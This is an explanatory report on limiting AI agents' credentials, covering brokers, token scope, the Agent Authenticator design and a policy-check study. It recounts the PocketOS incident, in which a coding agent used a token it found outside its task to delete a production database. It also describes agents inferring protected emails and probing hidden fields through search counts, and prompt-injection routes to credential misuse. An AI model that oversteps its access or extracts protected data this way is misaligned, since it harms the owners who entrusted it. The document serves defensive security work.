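Exact host names don't help if the broker misreads a request. Ghosh tested Tracekit Box by fuzzing (feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs to find errors) and uncovered nine flaws, six of them in the network proxy. In the most serious one, a malformed request could have carried the real secret to a different website while the log recorded the permitted one. Ghosh fixed all nine.

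These flaws show why a component that enforces a boundary should be small enough to check. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a broker of about 160 lines that checks signed tokens before it allows a tool call. Tracekit Box's proxy has about 4,600 lines because it has to interpret web traffic from a machine that may be hostile. Nobody has yet tested it with a capable agent that was told to escape.

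A permitted service can also send the credential back to the agent, because some services include parts of the request in their replies, for example in error messages. Tracekit Box searches replies for the secret, including several encoded forms, and blanks it out. Two of the nine flaws let parts of a secret through when the proxy handled a reply in pieces or when the blanked-out text combined with the text around it. A third left replies with certain unusual status codes unsearched.

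Searching for known values can't catch a new secret. When a program signs in to a service, the reply often contains a new access token. Docker masks such tokens before they reach the sandbox, but has an option to turn the masking off for programs that need the real reply. A service may also return secrets that belong to other systems. If somebody once committed the shop's `.env` file to its repository, the agent can download the database password through a broker that is working as designed.

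Hostile text might also lead an agent to use an attacker's credential instead of the user's. The agent could then upload private files to the attacker's account on a service the broker permits. Ubl and Arora explain that Vercel's proxy prevents this by overwriting any header of the same name that the sandboxed code has set. This works as long as the service doesn't accept a credential elsewhere in the request.

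A broker that inspects encrypted traffic has to decrypt it first. Tracekit Box does this by issuing its own certificates for the services that receive a secret. Some programs stop working because they accept only a particular certificate. By default, Tracekit Box doesn't inspect encrypted connections to other services, so the agent could send its placeholder there, though it would be useless to the recipient.

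### One store for many secrets

Moving every secret into a broker gives attackers a single place to break into. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines routers, which pass requests from many users to the companies that run AI models. A router holds a pool of credentials for those companies and handles every prompt, reply and tool result in plain text. An agent cannot tell whether the router has altered a reply, so it may carry out a tool call contained in an altered one.

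Stores of this kind have been breached. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 announcement by Hugging Face that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets on Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. The company advised affected users to replace their credentials. The announcement doesn't establish that the intruder copied or used every secret.

Jin and colleagues assume that no attacker has administrator rights on the machine that runs CapSeal, because such an attacker could read the secrets from the broker's memory. They suggest running the broker in a protected area of the processor that even the operating system can't read, but their prototype doesn't do this.

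For one developer, a broker is probably still safer than the usual practice of scattering the same keys across environment files, transcripts and tool configurations. It also lets the developer replace a leaked key in one place. It is less clear that a broker is safer for a platform with thousands of customers, since one break-in could expose every customer's secrets.

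## Limiting what a usable credential can do

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes booking management software for car rental businesses. The agent used an API token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. Both the database and the token belonged to the company's account at Railway, a cloud hosting provider.

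Both companies have published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it ran into a credential mismatch. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he said the agent decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, citing Crane's statement, reports that the agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

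Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, whereas a user who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. A Railway employee explained the same difference in Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), after another customer had lost a volume on 13 April.

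The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane said the agent's request had deleted them too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Abdelwahab says the request only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Railway restored the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post confirming this. Until the data was restored, PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup while Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

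Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation that a model gives afterwards is newly generated text and may not describe what caused the action. The agent also quoted one of its written rules, which forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API isn't a Git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it. Hossain and Mahmud found the same weakness in prohibitions that named settings but not effects.

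### Finding a token and using it

Some people on X told Crane he had given the agent too much access. He answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." The deletion was possible only because the agent could read the file containing the token and Railway accepted that token for deleting volumes. A sandbox that hid the file would have prevented the deletion. So would a token that worked only for domains, which would also have protected the database from a thief or any other program that found the file.

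Crane said Railway gave no warning that the token could delete volumes, and that he wouldn't have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of access clear, but says the right scope existed. A token can cover an account, a workspace or a single project, he says, and a project token can cover a single environment. Railway also supports OAuth for outside applications, with more specific permissions.

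But the three kinds of token, as he describes them, differ in how much of the account they cover, not in which actions they allow. A token for the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume. If the domains belonged to production, however, PocketOS would have needed a production token, which might have allowed the same deletion. The safest token for the job would have allowed only changes to domains.

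Other providers also combine routine and destructive actions in one scope. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that deletion can't be undone and lists `volumes:read_write` as the required scope. The scope's name suggests that an agent that needs it to make some other change to a volume could also delete the volume.

Railway has since made volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, according to its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). The token still permits the deletion, but the owner can reverse it if someone notices within that period. PocketOS noticed its deletion at once, whereas METR took three weeks to notice the theft of its API key.

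### Scope, lifetime, audience and key binding

The service that accepts a credential receives every request made with it, whichever program sends the request. A limit set at the service is therefore an enforced boundary, unless the agent has another credential for the same service. There are four common limits of this kind.

A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers. OAuth scopes are traditionally short labels like Akamai's. Ganesan describes an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, in which the program requests permissions as structured data. The online shop could use it to request a token that permits adding a domain to one project. If the agent then tried to delete a volume, the hosting service would check the token's permissions and refuse.

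A short lifetime limits how long a stolen or misplaced credential remains usable. If the PocketOS token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Expiry wouldn't have helped if the agent had found a fresh token, because the deletion took only seconds. A short lifetime also does little good if the agent can read the login that the program uses to get new tokens.

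A credential's audience determines which service may accept it. This matters when one login provider issues tokens for many services. Suppose the shop's agent sends a token to a hostile tool server. If the token names the tool server as its audience, the hosting service will reject it when the tool server tries to use it there. OAuth token exchange lets a program swap one token for another that works only at a particular service. But if the agent sends a stranger a token meant for the hosting service, the stranger can use it there.

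Key binding ties the credential to a private key, so it is no longer a bearer credential. In DPoP, the program that requests a token has a key pair, and the login provider links the token to the public key. The program signs each request with the private key, and the service checks both the token and the signature, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. If a security chip holds the private key, programs on the machine can request signatures but can't copy the key to another machine.

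Three of these limits mainly reduce the damage from theft, but nobody stole the PocketOS token. The agent used it from the company's own machine, at the service that issued it. Key binding would have stopped the agent only if it could not get requests signed with the key. Scope is the limit that matters when an honest agent has a working credential and a mistaken plan.

### The Agent Authenticator

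Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, combines all four limits with a statement that a person signs. It is modelled on passkeys, which let people log in to websites without a password. Each passkey is a key pair for one website, and the private key usually stays in secure hardware. The browser determines which website a signature is for, so a fake site can't obtain a login for the real one. Agents can't use passkeys directly because every login requires a gesture from a person.

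In Ganesan's design, a program separate from the agent keeps a different private key for each agent and service. Before the agent can use a key, a person signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate names the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. If the shop's agent wanted to add a domain, the request would go like this:

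1. The harness opens a connection to the hosting service and takes the service's address from that connection. The model can't supply a different address.
2. The service sends a challenge, a value it has never used before, so that nobody can reuse an old signature.
3. The authenticator checks that the mandate is still valid and permits this action at this service.
4. If the mandate lists the action as high-risk, the person sees a summary on their own device and signs for that one action.
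5. The authenticator signs a statement with the address, the challenge, the action, a fingerprint of the mandate and a counter that goes up each time.
6. The service checks the statement and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key. If the counter hasn't gone up, the service treats the key as cloned and revokes it.

A request to delete a volume would fail at the third step, and the service would also reject it at the sixth.

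Ganesan hasn't built a full version, so no one has measured how well it works or how people use it. He judges that the design would have blocked three of five past incidents, including the Nx theft, and contained the other two. The judgement on Nx depends on the victims' machines having no credentials on disk. That would require every service the developers used to accept the new scheme, or a broker to hold the old tokens for services that didn't.

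The design also has a weakness on ordinary computers. Secure hardware keeps programs from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator therefore signs only for processes it started, and checks this by tracing which process started which. Where that check is unreliable, hostile code might get signatures for anything the mandate allows without fresh approval. Ganesan also expects approval fatigue, and says only user studies can show whether people read the summaries carefully.

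### One call through a policy check

If a service doesn't offer narrow scopes, a company can put its own check between the agent and the service and keep the broad credential behind that check. Millstone and colleagues designed one called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, which controls both the request and the data that comes back.

Suppose an agent has to summarise one team's open issues in Jira, a program for tracking work, and the company's Jira credential can read every project. The agent asks for a list of up to 500 issues. The call then goes through these steps:

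1. Identity. The platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to the call. The identity isn't among the arguments that the model writes, so the agent can't claim to be another agent with a looser policy.
2. Translation. A component called a connector turns the call into terms that a policy can refer to. Here the action is "list", the resource is the collection of issues, and the arguments are the search conditions and the limit of 500.
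3. Decision. The result is permit, defer or deny. A denied call stops here. The check holds a deferred call without sending anything to Jira, and denies it if nobody approves it before a deadline.
4. Request narrowing. The check adds a condition that limits the search to the team's projects and lowers the limit to 100. It then sends the request with the company's credential, which the agent never receives.
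5. Response filtering. When Jira replies, the check drops any record the policy doesn't allow and removes fields such as private notes. It then masks text that matches certain patterns, such as passwords pasted into a description.

Only the filtered response enters the agent's context. A token's scope can usually determine whether the agent may read an issue, but it can't remove a password from the issue's text.

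### Why an agent's policy can only narrow the owner's

Two policies apply to each call. The person responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. Whoever sets up a particular agent can add an agent policy.

Every call is denied by default, and only the owner policy can make it eligible to proceed. The owner policy and the agent policy can each then make the decision stricter, and the strictest result applies. For example, if the owner policy defers changes to critical issues, those changes are still deferred even if the agent policy permits them.

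The same principle applies to the rest of the call. Suppose the owner policy allows a search q, returns at most n records and shows the fields in a set F. The agent policy adds the condition t, a limit of 100 and its own set of fields, A. The check combines them as follows:

- The search becomes q and t. Every record that meets both conditions also meets q.
- The limit becomes the smaller of n and 100, which can't exceed n.
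- The visible fields become F ∩ A, the fields that are in both sets, and all of these are in F.

Combining the owner's and agent's rules with "and", "smaller of" and "in both sets" can't allow anything the owner didn't. If T(P) is the set of exchanges that a policy P allows, then T(owner and agent) ⊆ T(owner). These operations also give the same result whatever order the rules are in. The credential is a further limit, since Jira refuses anything the credential doesn't cover.

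The guarantee covers what the policies allow, so a narrower search can still return records that the wider one didn't. If a search under the owner policy alone returns the first 200 issues in the company, adding the team condition may return a team issue that was number 350. The owner policy already allowed the agent to see that issue, but the 200-result limit had cut it off.

The proof also depends on the connector and the service handling the combined search correctly. The simulated service that Millstone and colleagues used for testing failed to do this in 116 trials of the main comparison. In 65 of them it applied a broader search than the check had sent, and in the rest it lost the order of the results. Leaving out all 116 trials barely changed the findings, but a similar fault in a real connector could let an agent see records that both policies exclude.

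### Results of 3,621 trials

The tests used simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a system for managing business requests. Millstone and colleagues ran 71 tasks three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

A trial had a trace failure if protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect. A trial counted as safe and useful if it had no trace failure, the agent used the expected tool, and a judging model found that the agent had done the permitted work without revealing a protected fact. The table gives the results for all four models.

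| Result | No rules | Six written rules | Six written rules and the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

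The main comparison is between the last two columns and uses only some of the 3,621 trials. Most scenarios had one task but some had as many as 12, so Millstone and colleagues planned in advance to weight every scenario equally. With that weighting, the check reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points and raised safe and useful completion by 21.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). The rise in completion was 19.1 points with a second judging model, and no person checked the judging models' decisions.

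Some of the fall in fulfilled tasks, from 79.1% to 60.9%, was intended. The policy was supposed to deny ten of the 71 tasks and defer two, and the scoring counted these as unfulfilled. If agents without the check completed all twelve, those tasks would account for about 17 of the 18 points. The true share is probably smaller. Agents with the check fulfilled 71.7% of the tasks in which it narrowed the request or filtered the response, so the check may also have caused some unintended failures. Only five tasks should have passed unchanged, too few to show how often the check would interfere with ordinary work.

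Filtering the contents of records prevented many failures that rules about access did not. With Claude Sonnet, rules about which calls and records to allow prevented trace failures in only 46.7% of trials, because an allowed record could still contain a secret. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, and masking whole fields and restricting changes raised it to 88.6%. When the check also masked patterns in the remaining text, no trial had a trace failure.

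A second model that reviewed Sonnet's messages did much worse, with trace failures in 58.6% of trials. It saw each message only after the agent had read the data or made the change, so it could not prevent either. The check also worked well on 20 tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker who adapted to the agent's replies. Trace failures occurred in 2 of 227 completed runs with the check and 173 of 231 without it.

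The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which has a commercial interest in a good result. They wrote both the policies and the tasks, so the policies matched the data that needed protection. That is a fair way to test whether the check enforces a policy, but a company would have to write its own policy without knowing which requests were coming. The researchers published their transcripts and analysis code, so others can recalculate the results.

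### Protected values that the agents worked out

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full check, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that had never entered its context. The agent had worked out the address from a person's visible name and the usual pattern of addresses at that domain. In some cases, it gave the address while explaining why it wouldn't disclose it. Guessing like this works for anything predictable, such as an email address or a default password, but wouldn't work for a long random API key.

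In another trial, the agent used row counts to learn about a hidden email field. It searched for records whose email contained certain text. The check removed the emails from the results but still showed how many records matched: two for "@partner", one for "yara" and one for "singh". The trace recorded no failure because no protected value had reached the agent.

This second method could be more serious for secrets. If a description contains a password and the agent can search for parts of it, the agent could in principle find the password one character at a time. Statistical databases have long had this problem, because someone can combine several permitted counts to learn a fact about one person. A policy could ban searches on hidden fields, but a simple ban would also block the conditions that the policy itself adds to narrow a request. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts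 or limiting the number of searches, but have tested neither.

### The difficulty of writing the right policy

A check in front of a service can allow domain changes and refuse deletions even if the service's own tokens can't be limited that way. But somebody first has to describe the service's actions and data in enough detail for a policy to refer to them. Tools often come without this information. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers came with a description of the structure of their output. For the rest, a company would have to write the description itself and update it whenever the service changed.

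The check also has to cover every way of using the service. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. He claims an agent can't "go rogue" there, but it could still misuse a permitted tool. And if the PocketOS token had still been on the disk, the agent could have bypassed the MCP server and sent the same request to the API.

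Even with a perfect description of the service, the right policy can depend on a request the user hasn't typed yet, as with the agent that comments on GitLab issues. A person could sign a new mandate for every task, but the mandates would become another series of approval prompts. The alternative is a standing policy that covers all the tasks the agent is likely to get, which will be too broad for any one of them. A company can reduce the problem by giving agents with different jobs different policies, as it would for employees.

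A policy applied to each call separately also can't limit the calls' combined effect. If the shop lets its agent refund up to £50 at a time, the agent can still make a thousand refunds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, names limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems. Millstone and colleagues have designed a rule for this, but their released prototype doesn't run it. The check would need a reliable record of earlier calls, and it would have to prevent two simultaneous calls from both counting as the last one allowed.

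Delegation makes it harder to tell whose authority a call uses. *Authorization Architectures* recommends tracking both who passed authority to whom and where the information behind a request came from. Suppose text in an email leads an agent that is summarising invoices to ask a finance agent for a payment. Under Ganesan's delegation rule, an agent can pass on only part of its own mandate, so an agent with a mandate to read invoices can't authorise a payment. This stops the payment only if the finance agent acts under the mandate it received with the request, rather than a standing mandate of its own to make payments. Millstone and colleagues' check can apply a policy to the finance agent's calls if the platform identifies that agent correctly, but it doesn't cover the messages between agents.

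Finally, the owner may grant too much. An agent policy can't exceed the owner's maximum, but that maximum may include deleting the production database. Software can find rules that contradict each other or never apply, but it can't determine whether the owner meant to allow something. PocketOS had an account-wide token because that was the easiest kind to make. A service could help prevent this by making the narrowest token the default and listing what each token can destroy before the user creates it.

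Granting too little access also causes problems. An agent may treat a filtered list as complete and report that a customer has no open complaints when the policy has hidden them. Telling the agent that some records are missing would prevent this mistake but would also reveal that the hidden records exist. An employee who can't get the work done may create a token with broader access, as happened at the company whose Confluence connection was blocked.

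Owners will sometimes get the policy wrong, so it helps if the service can undo what the agent did. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would have protected PocketOS even though the token was too broad, without anyone having to predict what the agent would do. The delay works for deletions because the service can keep the data in the meantime. If the agent had used the token to read customers' bookings and post them publicly, Railway could not have made them private again.
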